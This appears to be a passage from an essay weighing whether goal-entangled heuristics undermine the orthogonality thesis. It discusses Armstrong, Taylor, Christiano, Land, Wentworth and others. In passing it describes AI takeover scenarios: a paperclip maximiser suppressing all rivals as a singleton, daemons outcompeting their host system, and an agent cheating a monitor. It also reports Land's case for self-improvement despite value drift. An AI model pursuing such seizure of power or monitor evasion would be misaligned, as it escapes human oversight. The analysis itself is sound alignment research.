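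He allows that some final goals could need more checking than others. An agent that wanted a flourishing future might have to check that none of its computations were sentient, and this might add 5% to its work everywhere. He thinks the agent would do the extra work. A more efficient helper that hoarded resources would be useless to it, so the efficiency would be no reason to build one. This is a good answer for an agent that chooses its own helpers, but it doesn't cover rivals that somebody else built and that avoid the extra 5%.

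The total also depends on whether the 5% is added once to the whole computation or compounds at each level. If it is added once, it stays at 5% however long the chain is. If each level multiplied the work by 1.05, a chain of 25 levels would take 3.4 times as much computation, and one of 100 levels about 130 times as much. Yudkowsky expects the smaller increase because he thinks the lower levels are largely independent of the final goal. That is plausible for laying rails, but less so for an agent whose value function mixes its final reward into every estimate. Such an agent couldn't switch final goals by changing only the end of the chain. A developer could still train a new agent for the new goal, and its value function would reflect that goal from the start.

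### Armstrong's three steps

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, tries to extend his argument from theoretical agents to ones people could build. He leaves out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent. For instance, an agent that took twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly function.

Armstrong first considers which agents could exist, whether or not anyone could build them. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, pursues whatever reward signal it receives. Armstrong imagines giving such an agent a goal and asking it to design a limited agent that would pursue that goal in our world. If it could, the limited agent is possible, even though its designer is not. Anyone who denies that the limited agent is possible must hold that a highly motivated society would fail to build one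 after a million years of well-funded work, and that neither training nor evolution could produce one.

Armstrong then argues that if people can build human-level AI, there is very little constraint on its goals. Human goals vary enormously, and what people do for instrumental reasons varies even more. A gunman can make someone file papers or solve equations without changing that person's intelligence. Armstrong proposes an AI that combines a capable system that values its own survival with a simple monitor that punishes the system whenever some measurable goal isn't being met. A corporation with employees works in a similar way.

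This design partly avoids entanglement because the capable system keeps its old final goal and the heuristics that go with it. It only has to learn the new job, as an employee would. The developer has to provide for that learning and for a monitor that measures the goal well enough that the system can't satisfy it by cheating.

For superhuman AI, Armstrong suggests giving a human-level AI with the desired goal access to an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately predicts the consequences of decisions. The AI would ask the Oracle what each option would lead to and choose the best. If no such combination could work, he argues, then the ability to predict would somehow be available only to agents with certain goals. But if the Oracle only evaluates plans that the human-level AI proposes, the combination may miss strategies that a superintelligence with its own heuristics would find.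 To avoid this, the Oracle would also have to suggest plans for the desired goal.

Armstrong says that his arguments make the thesis more likely for agents people could build, but don't prove it. He thinks it very unlikely that all superintelligences designed by humans would converge on a few goals. His case is less strong against the weaker view that large categories of goals are out of reach, which is close to the limit reading. An earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, made stronger claims. It said that people who could build human-level AI could give it "more or less any final goals", and that readers could assume the theoretical thesis until someone produced a goal for which it failed. The published version drops the second claim.

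### From unlimited to limited computing power

The argument from AIXI is the clearest one for orthogonality and also the one that entanglement threatens most. An agent that can calculate everything needs no heuristics, so it can't have any that depend on its goal. In the comments on Arbital, Paul Christiano considered the argument from unlimited agents the only robust one, but pointed out that it doesn't cover efficiency.

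Efficiency needs a separate argument, as noughts and crosses and chess illustrate. A machine with unlimited computing power would play both games perfectly, but a laptop can do so only at noughts and crosses, because chess has too many lines of play to search. Two goals in one environment could differ in the same way. If an engine has a good heuristic for only one of them, the other may take hundreds of thousands of times as much search, even though a machine with unlimited computing power would handle both equally well.

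Armstrong's imaginary designer doesn't guarantee a capable agent for every goal. With unlimited resources, it could find the best paperclip-making program that fits on a given computer, but the best program for a goal might still be poor. For Yudkowsky's goal of controlling a cryptographic hash of the universe, it would presumably do little better than chance. Armstrong's argument requires the best limited agent to be highly capable, which depends on whether the environment has regularities that make good shortcuts possible for that goal.

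Yudkowsky could again count a lack of shortcuts as part of the goal's tractability, but his main reply is about the burden of proof. By early 2017, researchers had described agents that could reason about their own modifications while keeping an arbitrary utility function. These agents needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about, or, ignoring constants, about four billion steps for a statement of size five and 10<sup>308</sup> for one of size ten. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who thinks all AIs will end up valuing sentient life must claim that researchers can make such a procedure efficient for protecting life but never for making paperclips. He sees no hint of this in the work so far.

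He is right that the burden of proof is on that opponent, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if efficient shortcuts existed only for goals that people approve of. But the limit reading makes a less specific claim, that shortcuts are much easier to find for some goals than for others. Limited agents face that kind of unevenness in most problems, so someone who expects 95% efficiency for nearly every goal needs evidence too. The work on self-modifying agents provides little, because its agents are so slow that they haven't yet had to rely on the learned heuristics that cause entanglement.

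Christiano suggested that orthogonality might fail because useful algorithms naturally optimise sensory signals, so that redirecting them to anything else would take a constant fraction of an agent's resources. A developer with more resources could make up for that. Christiano also suggested that, at some fixed level of organisation, a system's behaviour has to reflect something about its goals, so generic behaviour at that level can't serve an arbitrary goal. He expected this to mean at least slightly more work for complex goals. The evidence would have to show how the extra work grows as tasks get harder. If it stays in proportion, the view that entanglement only raises the cost of unusual goals still holds, even if some goals take more resources than others. If it multiplies with each further step of planning, as the search does in the chess example, no realistic budget will be enough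 for some goals.

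## The view that entanglement limits which goals capable agents can have

Yudkowsky's most general argument for orthogonality is that there are a great many possible minds. If a mind takes a million bits to describe, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> of them, so the claim that at least one has some property has that many chances to be true. Geraschenko, in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment on Yudkowsky's article, objected that a vast space can still have strict rules. For example, none of the infinitely many whole numbers has two different prime factorisations. Yudkowsky agreed that the size of the space doesn't settle the matter by itself. Geraschenko agreed that AIs needn't all end up with the same goal, but he expected high intelligence to restrict an agent's goals somehow, and he wanted people to find out how.

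Critics of orthogonality have since proposed several restrictions on which goals capable agents can have. Some come from the concepts an agent uses to represent its goal, some from competition between agents, and one from what an agent can check while it retrains itself. Any of them would support the limit reading if it were severe enough. But most don't depend on entanglement, since they would apply even to an agent whose heuristics served every goal equally well.

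### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor rejects both strong orthogonality and its opposite, the diagonality thesis, which says that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Her own view, published in 2024 as the obliqueness thesis, is that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that converge as the agent gets smarter and values that stay fixed. Some parts of an agent change with intelligence without all converging to the same point. She guesses, very roughly, that intelligence and values are three degrees away from diagonal, which would severely limit the goals capable agents can have, though she adds that it's unclear what the number measures.

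One of Taylor's arguments starts from limited computing power. In the usual model, an ideal agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. No agent can do this exactly in a complicated environment. Unintelligent agents will therefore tend to have inconsistent beliefs and preferences, and intelligent ones have a reason to make them consistent. Someone with circular preferences among tea, coffee and milk, for example, will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps will have the original drink and three pennies fewer. She concludes that an agent's values can't be independent of its intelligence.

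This is right about muddled values, but a desire for as many paperclips as possible is consistent, and so is a desire for human welfare. Pressure towards consistency gives no reason to prefer either. Taylor uses the same fact against the diagonality thesis, since expected utility theory doesn't specify which utility function an agent has. Yudkowsky told Geraschenko that every argument he knew of that relied on orthogonality would still work if orthogonality covered only agents without circular preferences.

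Taylor goes further, using logical induction to describe how an agent's values might keep changing even after it has become fairly consistent. Logical induction is an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. It works like a betting market in which each statement has a contract that pays a dollar if the statement is true, and the contract's price is the statement's probability. The traders are computer programs, and more of them join over time. A theorem prover gradually works out the consequences of some axioms and settles each contract when it proves or refutes the statement.

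Suppose contracts on a statement and its negation each trade at 60 cents. A trader can sell one of each for $1.20 and will owe only a dollar, whichever is true. Such trades push the two prices towards a total of one dollar, even when the statement is undecidable, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute it. The theorem prover will never settle a contract on an undecidable statement, so its price could end up at any of many values consistent with the other prices.

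These open prices resemble values because no amount of reasoning settles them. But they shift as the market develops, and it's hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable. Taylor imagines an agent that stores its utilities as extra symbols in the market. The agent's judgements about what is worth having would become more consistent and more plausible by the market's standards, so reflection would change its goals.

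A designer could avoid this by keeping the utility function out of the market. The agent would have a fixed rule for counting paperclips and would use the market only to estimate how many paperclips each action would produce. As it reasoned, it would revise its estimates without changing the rule.

Taylor doubts that such a separation would survive in a powerful system. Several proposed designs contain a huge search through possible programs, and the search might find a program that is itself a capable agent with its own aims, which researchers call an optimisation daemon. A daemon could outcompete the system that found it, and the fixed rule would then no longer determine what happens. This is a good reason to expect trouble from naive designs, but it does not show that every design has the problem, or that a paperclip goal is harder to protect from daemons than other goals.

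Logical induction doesn't depend on entangled heuristics either. Its traders are somewhat like heuristics, since each profits from some pattern, but they profit by being right, whatever the agent's goals are.

### When an agent's concepts change

A goal has to refer to things the agent believes exist. Taylor calls an agent's account of what exists its ontology, and she points out that intelligent agents revise theirs. Evolution gave people desires for food and acceptance long before anyone had heard of atoms. Someone who learns physics then has to work out what those desires refer to in a world of particles and fields. Taylor finds the known methods for translating goals between ontologies unsatisfactory, and she isn't convinced that a good one exists. She thinks paperclips are a natural thing to care about at roughly human intelligence, but that the category becomes more artificial as an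 agent's understanding improves.

Readers of a later essay on the subject argued about how much such discoveries matter. One observed that physics students don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after a course on quantum mechanics. Another answered that losing belief in a creator God can change a person's goals a great deal. The difference seems to be whether the discovery removes what the goal was about. Art and sex still exist for someone who has learned quantum mechanics, but a person who wanted to please God and stops believing in him no longer thinks there is anyone to please.

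The goal of making paperclips, like the goal of getting dinner, seems likely to survive a change of ontology, because a bent wire doesn't disappear when an agent learns what wire is made of. There would be borderline cases. Geraschenko asked whether a paperclip maximiser might take liberties with the definition once it learned that static electricity can hold sheets of paper together. Perhaps it would, but an agent that filled the universe with electrostatic paper-holders would have a goal just as odd as its original one. Changes of ontology do most damage to goals like maximising phlogiston, another of Geraschenko's examples, which chemists once thought was a substance that burning things gave off.

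Taylor has a related argument that doesn't depend on goals breaking down. She takes strong orthogonality to imply that the code for an agent is about as long as the code for its intelligence and the code for its goal put together:

$$K(I,G)\approx K(I)+K(G)+c$$

Here *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program, *I* is the intelligence, *G* is the goal and *c* is a constant. But a goal can reuse concepts that the agent needs anyway. If *M* is the number of bits they have in common, the total is closer to

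$$K(I,G)\approx K(I)+K(G)-M(I,G)$$

so goals that fit the agent's existing concepts take less code to add.

Suppose two goals would each take 100 bits to write from scratch, and the agent's concepts supply 40 bits of the first and 20 bits of the second. The second goal then needs 20 more bits than the first, which is less than three characters of ordinary text. A developer who could write the goal in directly would hardly notice the difference. But if agents turned up by chance, with each extra bit halving the odds, agents with the second goal would be about a million times rarer, which is close to a prohibition. Real training isn't a random draw of programs, so the million isn't a forecast. The mechanism is related to entanglement, because what the agent has already learned makes some goals easier to add than others.

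Taylor expects reflection to change values for another reason. People who think hard about ethics tend to notice that cases they had treated differently are alike. They might, for example, give up the idea that being the same person requires having the same atoms. A superintelligence would presumably notice many more of these similarities. Yudkowsky's account of the paperclip maximiser on Arbital contains a reply. The maximiser judges new code for itself by how many paperclips the code would lead to, and never considers whether wanting paperclips is justified. A similarity between cases would interest it only if overlooking the similarity would lead to fewer paperclips. People revise their values partly because they want those values to be justifiable, and an agent could lack that desire.

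Taylor relies directly on entangled heuristics only when she discusses the human brain. The parts of the brain that seem to hold a person's values may work like a learned value function, with facts and wants mixed together. If that function is the only record of the goal, the person can't update the function with new facts without risking a change to the goal. This is a difficulty for agents built that way, but a developer can avoid it by keeping a separate record of the reward, as reinforcement learning already does during training.

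### Goals too big for the agent

The 2026 essay *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* separates two senses of "goal". A revealed goal is one that an outside observer assigns to something to explain why it persists or spreads. In this sense, a growing ice crystal has the goal of growing. An internal goal is one that the agent represents in its own model of the world. An observer can describe a revealed goal in terms far beyond the agent's understanding, but an agent can only have internal goals that its world model can represent. So a worm with 302 neurons can't want a job, although it can want to avoid the cold.

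Even a superintelligent agent would face this restriction. An agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so its model has to compress that world, and some concepts will always be too large to fit.

The reply that conceptual complexity is part of a goal's tractability works well here. An agent that couldn't represent a goal couldn't pursue it for pay either, so the comparison behind the strong form is unaffected. The worm is also a poor guide to capable agents because it combines a complicated goal with hardly any intelligence, and Bostrom had already set such cases aside. For a superintelligence, the goals too complex to represent would be things like arranging every atom in the galaxy in a pattern that has no short description, whereas a paperclip is simple enough for a child to understand.

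The essay's argument about selection is more relevant. Evolution selects animals for spreading their genes, but an animal's internal goals are things like food and safety, which served that end in the past. The same process gives the animal a world model in which it can represent those goals. Goals and beliefs therefore develop together, and the author expects something similar when training selects an AI. If so, anyone who understood the training well enough could predict a good deal about the resulting goals. But that wouldn't limit which goals an AI could have. If a developer selected for paperclip production, beliefs and goals could develop together around paperclips.

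### Values as shortcuts

Heylighen, in his August 2026 paper, ties values to heuristics more closely than any of these writers. Living things have to keep repairing and rebuilding themselves, and he bases the difference between good and bad on what helps or hinders that process. Natural selection gave them what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, which reject a bad action before it can kill the organism. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry without having to estimate the chance of poisoning. A value of this kind is a heuristic, so removing the animal's values would also remove its ability to choose quickly.

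Heylighen argues that an intelligence separated from values would run into the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which possible consequences are relevant when there are far too many to evaluate. He thinks large language models avoid the problem because they learn human values along with human knowledge from human writing, and so learn what to pay attention to. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them.

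This argument depends on entangled heuristics more clearly than any other, and it shows that an agent needs some values to guide its attention. The orthogonality thesis allows for that, because it separates intelligence only from any particular set of values. A paperclip maximiser would have values too, and it could acquire a distaste for brittle wire that worked as fast as the animal's distaste for bitter berries. Strange goals also don't make utility especially hard to calculate. Heylighen himself points out that a shopper with 24 criteria couldn't say exactly how a product scores on each or how much weight each deserves, and a count of paperclips is far easier to specify than that.

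The view is still right that the human writing models train on is mostly about human purposes, so it offers more ready-made guidance for pursuing those than for pursuing alien ones. That could make ordinary human goals easier to train. But people have also written at length about misers, gamblers and tyrants, and a model can learn from this writing what matters to someone whose goals most readers would reject.

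### Land's claim about instrumental values

The philosopher Nick Land holds that intelligence pushes goals in a definite direction. He starts from the convergent aims of self-preservation, efficiency, gaining resources and creativity, which he calls Omohundro drives after the researcher Steve Omohundro. Land thinks these drives, which most people regard as instrumental, are the only real purposes. Pollack quotes his reason in *Of Machines and Monkeys*: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." Hypertrophy means overgrowth, so the idea is that something useful becomes so important to an animal that the animal pursues it for its own sake.

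Land holds that the drive to become more intelligent is the one that improves all the others, and that agents without it will lose to agents that have it. He therefore dislikes the story of Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill, and replaces the pill with one that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land argues that refusing this pill means trusting something else more than intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing, which he considers self-defeating. One reader replied that Gandhi could instead look for a way to become more intelligent that was less likely to alter his values, or first try to work out what preserving them would involve.

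Pollack finds it plausible that final values began as exaggerated instrumental ones, as Land claims, though he calls Land's confidence that there are no purposes beyond nature a statement of faith. The claim about origins supports variety in final values at least as well as convergence, because many different instrumental values could be exaggerated. For example, people pursue sugar, gossip and chess for their own sake, and all three interests plausibly grew out of something useful.

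### What a paperclip maximiser has to carry

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, makes Land's position more definite. It claims that among agents that improve themselves and compete in rich environments, those whose goals directly involve intelligence and keeping options open should have a systematic advantage. The essay draws on Taylor's view that beliefs and values don't separate cleanly, and adds Land's view that their entanglement has a direction. It lists five burdens that a paperclip maximiser would carry, though some look lighter when we consider whether a rival would carry them too.

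| Burden on the paperclip maximiser | Would a rival that wanted only intelligence carry it? |
|---|---|
| Learning enough science, economics and strategy to win | Yes |
| Keeping the idea of a paperclip coherent as its concepts change | It would need a coherent idea of intelligence instead |
| Still treating paperclips as a final goal after learning how it came to want them | Yes, since its own goal would have a history too |
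| Refusing changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable | Partly, since it would have to refuse changes that made it stop wanting intelligence |
| Defending its future against rivals that pursue general capability directly | Yes |

Learning that its goal arose by accident hardly burdens an agent. As one reader of the essay remarked, people know that evolution gave them their values by accident, and they still care about the same things. The real burdens are translating between paperclips and the agent's best physics, and passing up some useful changes to itself. lumpenspace accepts that the translation is possible and argues only that, in ruthless competition, an agent doing it may lose to one that isn't.

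Selection against agents with a small handicap is weak in a single contest but overwhelming over a long series. In the comments on Arbital, Paul Christiano considered a case where two projects compete to take over the world and luck often makes one of them twice or half as productive as expected. A project with a 5% handicap would still win about 48% of the time. But if two populations of agents competed for resources over many rounds, and the handicapped one shrank by 5% relative to its rival in each, its relative size after a hundred rounds would be 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%, of what it was at the start.

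The usual reply is that a paperclip maximiser can do science for now, because science leads to more paperclips later. lumpenspace grants this, but says that it doesn't settle whether the agent's motives would survive reflection and surprises that nobody can plan for. That is fair. Yet the rival has a difficulty of its own, because wanting intelligence for its own sake can lead an agent to think too much. Suppose an agent spends a fraction *x* of its resources on thinking and the rest on growing, and that thinking makes growth more efficient, with diminishing returns:

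$$g(x)=(1-x)\sqrt{x}$$

Growth is fastest when *x* is one third. An agent that valued intelligence so much that it spent 90% of its resources on thinking would grow only about a quarter as fast. The rival could see this and spend less on thinking now to have more intelligence later. But the paperclip maximiser does the same kind of planning when it pursues science, so the rival would have no obvious advantage over it.

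Ants are an example of the same point in actual evolution. One reader of the essay pointed out that ants are enormously successful without being clever, and that agents which copied themselves quickly and with few resources might beat sophisticated ones by being numerous and varied. lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with people to rule the universe, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. In a separate discussion of the essay, a critic argued that thinking uses energy, so selection removes any intelligence that uses more energy than it brings in. The natural winners might then be space probes with just enough intelligence to spread and consume. Others replied that thinking also helps agents get energy, as the success of humans shows. Both sides seem right about their own examples, which together imply that selection favours agents with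 enough intelligence for their circumstances, a much weaker claim than that it favours agents whose goal is intelligence.

The essay's other evidence comes from human history. An urge to explore the next valley has led people to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and a desire for status has produced rockets and abstract mathematics. lumpenspace takes this to show that goals broaden as intelligence grows. But the essay also mentions birth control and monasteries, which natural selection would hardly favour. If intelligence allowed people to escape the pressures that shaped them, selection may be a poor guide to what even more intelligent agents will want.

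None of these arguments depends on heuristics being entangled with goals, though entanglement could strengthen them. If an unusual goal also left an agent with worse heuristics, the agent would have a larger handicap than translation alone would cause, and competition would select against it more strongly.

### An early winner

Selection can't remove a strange goal if the agent that holds it has already eliminated its competitors. An AI that wanted paperclips might gain a decisive lead early, suppress every rival and keep its goal indefinitely. Writers on AI call such an unchallenged power a singleton. lumpenspace treats this possibility as the crux and doesn't claim it is impossible, but argues that the winner would still need a great deal of intelligence to watch for new threats, repair itself, police its descendants and run a territory larger than a solar system. In the comments, lumpenspace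 adds that Rome, the Mongol khanate and the British Empire each dominated their own world for a while, but none of them escaped selection.

Staying in control takes intelligence, but intelligence can serve a fixed goal. A paperclip maximiser that ruled the galaxy would keep studying possible threats because they could endanger its paperclips. The empires are an imperfect comparison, since they had foreign rivals and relied on officials with ambitions of their own. An AI that could make exact copies of itself, and check them, might have neither problem. It is much harder to say whether the AI could keep checking its copies reliably over enormous distances and times.

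Christiano described how selection could continue inside a powerful agent with no rivals left. Some of the agent's internal processes might become good at spreading themselves in ways that undermine its overall goal, and restraining them would take constant effort. An agent that wanted only to expand its influence might put less effort into this and let competition change its character. But Christiano also suggested that competent behaviour might require such effort whatever the goal. An animal whose cells all multiplied freely would die of cancer, even if it wanted as many offspring as possible. If every capable agent has to restrain its parts, the effort doesn't put any particular goal at a disadvantage.

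lumpenspace lists several findings that would weaken the essay's case. Capable models might preserve their exact training targets through major changes in their concepts, or systems that modify themselves might protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards keeping their options open. Agents with narrow targets might regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence in complex environments. Reflection might turn out not to unsettle parochial goals, in humans or in AIs. Finally, a singleton might lock in a simple goal before selection had time to act.

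The essay commendably states what would count against it, but its test about exact training targets is too easy to pass. Suppose a system trained to make paperclips came to prefer staples as its understanding grew. It would have failed to preserve its target, but this would not weaken the orthogonality thesis, because a capable agent would still have a pointless goal. The drift would support the direction Land proposes only if it ran towards intelligence or keeping options open, and did so from many different starting goals.

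### Goals that an agent can check

Christiano's most specific suggestion is that only some tractable goals might remain stable when a powerful agent with limited computing power reflects on itself and rebuilds itself. Yudkowsky reports on Arbital that Christiano gives this a significant probability, although it isn't the hypothesis he favours. One possible reason is that an agent can adequately supervise its own retraining only when its goal is a direct function of its sense data.

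The reasoning is presumably something like this. A capable agent keeps retraining its own parts, including its heuristics, and each round needs a signal to distinguish good results from bad. If the agent wants a particular reading from a sensor, it can check every new heuristic against the sensor itself and correct its mistakes each time. If it wants diamonds to exist somewhere out of sight, it has to rely on its own model to judge whether they do, and that model is one of the parts it is retraining. If each round preserved 99% of the previous version's correct judgements and nothing ever restored the lost ones, only 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, would remain after a hundred rounds.

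Unlike most of the case for the view that entanglement limits goals, Christiano's suggestion bears directly on heuristics. It gives a reason why good shortcuts might be harder to learn and maintain for some goals than for others, which entanglement alone doesn't. But the difficulty wouldn't depend on how unusual a goal is, and goals that are good for people might be among the harder ones.

An agent could slow the decay by comparing new versions of its model with an old copy, or by detecting diamonds in several independent ways. Humans are a practical counterexample because they learn from pleasure, pain and other internal signals, yet care about dead strangers and about their own reputations after death, which they will never be able to check. But Christiano was worried about a mind that rewrites itself thousands of times, which no human has done.

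Even if he is right, many possible goals would remain, and they needn't be sensible. An agent that could care only about its sense data couldn't want to fill the universe with paperclips, but it could want its camera to show as many paperclips as possible, and it could become extremely capable at arranging that.

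## The reply that most competence serves almost any goal

An agent that switched from making paperclips to making diamonds would no longer need its intuitions about wire, but it could still use most of what it knew about mining, electricity and transport. According to the convergence reply, this is the normal case, because agents with different goals have to work in the same world.

### No free lunch

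The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule this out, because they imply that no skill is useful in general. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains them with a simple sum. Suppose an algorithm *A* searches for good solutions to a problem *f* that it can learn about only by trying things. Its expected performance is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi\mid A]=\sum_f P(f)\,\Phi(A,f)$$

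where *P*(*f*) is the probability that the problem comes up and *Φ*(*A*, *f*) is how well the algorithm does on it. If every possible problem is equally likely, the sum is the same for every algorithm. A method that looks for low ground by walking downhill does no better on average than one that walks uphill.

For example, suppose three boxes each contain either a prize or nothing, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. If someone opens a box and finds a prize, four arrangements remain, and each unopened box contains a prize in two of them. No rule for choosing boxes can improve the odds of finding a prize, because the opened box gives no information about the others.

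The LessWrong writer tailcalled (2022), in *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, applies the theorems to goals. A student who answers 2 + 2 and 3 × 2 correctly earns two points under ordinary marking, but gets minus two if the teacher deducts a point for each correct answer. Correct arithmetic therefore earns zero points on average across the two marking schemes. But people meet far more situations that reward correct arithmetic than punish it, so the average over all conceivable tasks is irrelevant to them.

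The example also shows the difference between knowledge and habit. If the student knew that the marking was backwards, she could write wrong answers on purpose. Her arithmetic would do no harm, and she would only have to drop the habit of writing down the answers she worked out. The theorems apply to an algorithm that can't find out in advance what will score well, but an agent that knows its goal can often adjust.

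Defenders of the convergence reply have to say what real tasks have in common and why the skills agents learn would fit it. Pointing out that real problems are not all equally likely isn't enough because, as Wolpert warns, an uneven distribution could just as easily favour the walker who goes uphill.

### Common subtasks

In an essay, tailcalled replies that real tasks share subtasks. No real agent can compare every plan, so it has to break its problem into smaller ones, and many of these recur whatever its goal. General intelligence consists of methods for solving these recurring problems, and it would not exist if every goal needed its own algorithm.

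This reply extends instrumental convergence from things agents want, such as money, to ways of thinking. Convolutional networks, for example, scan every part of an image for the same small patterns. Because of how light interacts with the world, this is useful whether someone wants to sort parcels or find tumours. The argument doesn't require intelligence to have a simple core, since researchers could reach general ability by accumulating many small tricks.

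People manage a great variety of tasks, so I think the argument shows that some competence must be goal-general, but not how much. An agent could have excellent general methods and still depend on goal-specific heuristics for its best performance, as a chess engine does.

### Heuristics that come from the environment

In *What's General-Purpose Search?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) argues that heuristics tend to depend on the environment and not much on the goal. He describes a colleague whose jobs over two years included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and shipping books abroad before Christmas. The colleague did most of these things only once, so he can't have learned a new set of heuristics for each. Wentworth calls the planning part of this ability general-purpose search, a process that accepts any goal from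 a wide range and returns a plan for achieving it.

Such a search can be efficient partly because different goals face the same constraints. Someone with a full calendar benefits from looking for a free slot first, whether she is planning a holiday, a workout or a trip to the cinema. This heuristic would be of little use if she had plenty of time, so its usefulness depends much more on her circumstances than on what she wants to do.

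Agents can also generate heuristics by relaxing a problem, which means ignoring some of its constraints, solving the easier version and using that solution as a guide to the original problem. A shopper might first look for a free evening, ignoring fuel, distance and the frozen food that will melt on the way home. She then adjusts the plan to account for these. An agent that can do this can produce heuristics for goals it has never had.

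Caching, which means storing the solutions to common subproblems, saves further work. Wentworth doesn't count a cached solution as a heuristic, because it mostly speeds up the search without steering it. Lucius Bushnaq, a commenter, disagrees. He sees caching and relaxation as the same trick of replacing a hard problem with a related one that is easier because it has fewer constraints or because the agent already knows the answer. For entanglement, what the agent stores matters more than this disagreement. A route to the station is useful for any goal that involves catching a train, but a stored verdict that a chess position is winning is useful mainly for winning.

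Wentworth adds that planning involves changing goals. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner may first look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, using the same procedure with a different destination. An agent that plans this way can already search for ways to reach many goals, at least as subgoals, although giving a trained system a new final goal may be harder.

### Three destinations in a maze

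Wentworth's example of a maze makes it possible to check how far one heuristic can go. Without the walls, the shortest route to any destination is a straight line. If the walker is at *x* and the destination is at *g*, its length is

$$h(x,g)=\sqrt{(x_1-g_1)^2+(x_2-g_2)^2}$$

Walls can't make the shortest route shorter, so an estimate that ignores them is never too high. A* search, a standard method, adds this estimate to the distance already covered and explores the partial route with the lowest total first. Because the estimate is never too high, the search finds a shortest route if there is one.

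Suppose a walker reaches a crossing at (6, 6), in metres from the maze's south-west corner. Straight passages lead to points three metres north, east and south. The table gives the straight-line distance from each point to three possible destinations.

| Next point | Fountain at (9, 13) | Gate at (13, 3) | Bench at (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (6, 9) | 5.0 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| East (9, 6) | 7.0 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
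| South (6, 3) | 10.4 | 7.0 | 5.0 |

The walker's first guess should be north for the fountain, east for the gate and south for the bench. For the fountain, the northern route starts with a total of 3 + 5 = 8 metres and the eastern one with 10. If the northern passage bends back so far that its total rises above 10, the walker should try east instead. The same formula works for all three destinations, and the walker doesn't have to learn anything new when the destination changes.

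The formula works because the destination is one of its inputs. An agent trained only to reach the fountain might never learn the formula, since storing the numbers in the fountain column would work equally well at this crossing. If it were then sent to the bench, it would go north, the worst of the three choices. Wentworth's argument therefore applies to heuristics that take the goal as an input. It is less reassuring about an agent whose training never required it to keep the goal separate.

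The formula also fails if the goal is to visit every cell of the maze, because there is no single destination to measure from. The walker could instead always go to the nearest unvisited cell, but this can waste a lot of steps. Suppose a corridor extends three cells to the walker's left and ten to its right, and the walker has already visited the first cell on the left. The nearest unvisited cell is on the right, and remains so until the walker reaches that end. It then has to walk back to the left end, for a total of 10 + 13 = 23 steps. Going left first would take only 3 + 13 = 16.

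Relaxation can still produce a heuristic for this goal, but a general way of generating heuristics doesn't guarantee that good ones will be easy to find. If the walker ignores the layout and counts the cells left to visit, there are twelve, so the job must take at least twelve steps. That is correct, but it leaves out the long walk back. Visiting every cell resembles the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, and Wolpert suggests that researchers may have spent thousands of person-years developing algorithms for it.

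In a comment summarising Wentworth's argument, Leon Lang wrote that heuristics seem not to depend on the goal "at least for similar types of goals", such as reaching any given city. That qualification fits the maze, where reaching any of the three destinations is one type of goal and visiting every cell is another.

### Shared steps without shared shortcuts

The convergence reply needs agents with different goals to share heuristics as well as intermediate steps. Yudkowsky's Arbital article on instrumental convergence helps show how much the two can differ. He expects an agent that makes diamonds and one that makes paperclips to transport energy in much the same way, perhaps through superconducting cables, but not to follow the same policy from start to finish. He is more confident about broad strategies than narrow ones, since almost any ambitious agent would acquire resources but far fewer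 would mine them with pickaxes.

Heuristics are usually narrow. Both agents might look for minerals, but one needs carbon and the other iron, so a rock worth examining for one may be worthless to the other. Their skill at moving energy carries over better because a cable's efficiency doesn't depend on what it powers. Shared steps lead to shared heuristics when an agent can judge how well it has done a step without referring to its final goal. This is true of designing a cable, partly true of finding minerals, and hardly true of deciding which facts are interesting.

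Yudkowsky also observes that two very strong chess engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve a problem the same way, since the weak engines' quirks might lead them to different solutions. If this holds for agents with different goals, their methods for shared steps should become more alike as they improve. But the limited agents that depend most on shortcuts would also differ most in the shortcuts they use.

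Another difficulty is defining what it means for a skill to help with a goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to promote a goal, and examines accounts based on probability and on fit. Whether a skill helps also depends on what it is compared with. In Yudkowsky's example, buying a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco gets the traveller closer to the city than doing nothing, but it is a poor strategy when someone else is selling a ticket for $400. Similarly, walking to the nearest unvisited cell is better than wandering at random but much worse than taking the best route. A heuristic can therefore be useful for almost every goal and still leave most agents that rely on it far less capable than they could be.

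### Simplicity as a rival explanation

Logan Zoellner, commenting on tailcalled's essay, argued that general intelligence depends on simplicity, not convergence. He gave the example of an algorithm that has to win at Go and factor large integers. The two tasks share no subgoals, he said, but an algorithm that favours simple hypotheses would still do better at them than one that doesn't.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives this idea a formal basis. It measures a problem's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and proves that some algorithms outperform others if simpler problems are more likely. This assumption is very different from treating all problems as equally likely, which would make almost all of them patternless. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues note in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role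 of Inductive Biases* (2023) that the chance that a program can shorten a random string by *k* bits or more is at most 2<sup>1−*k*</sup>, which for 20 bits is less than one in 500,000.

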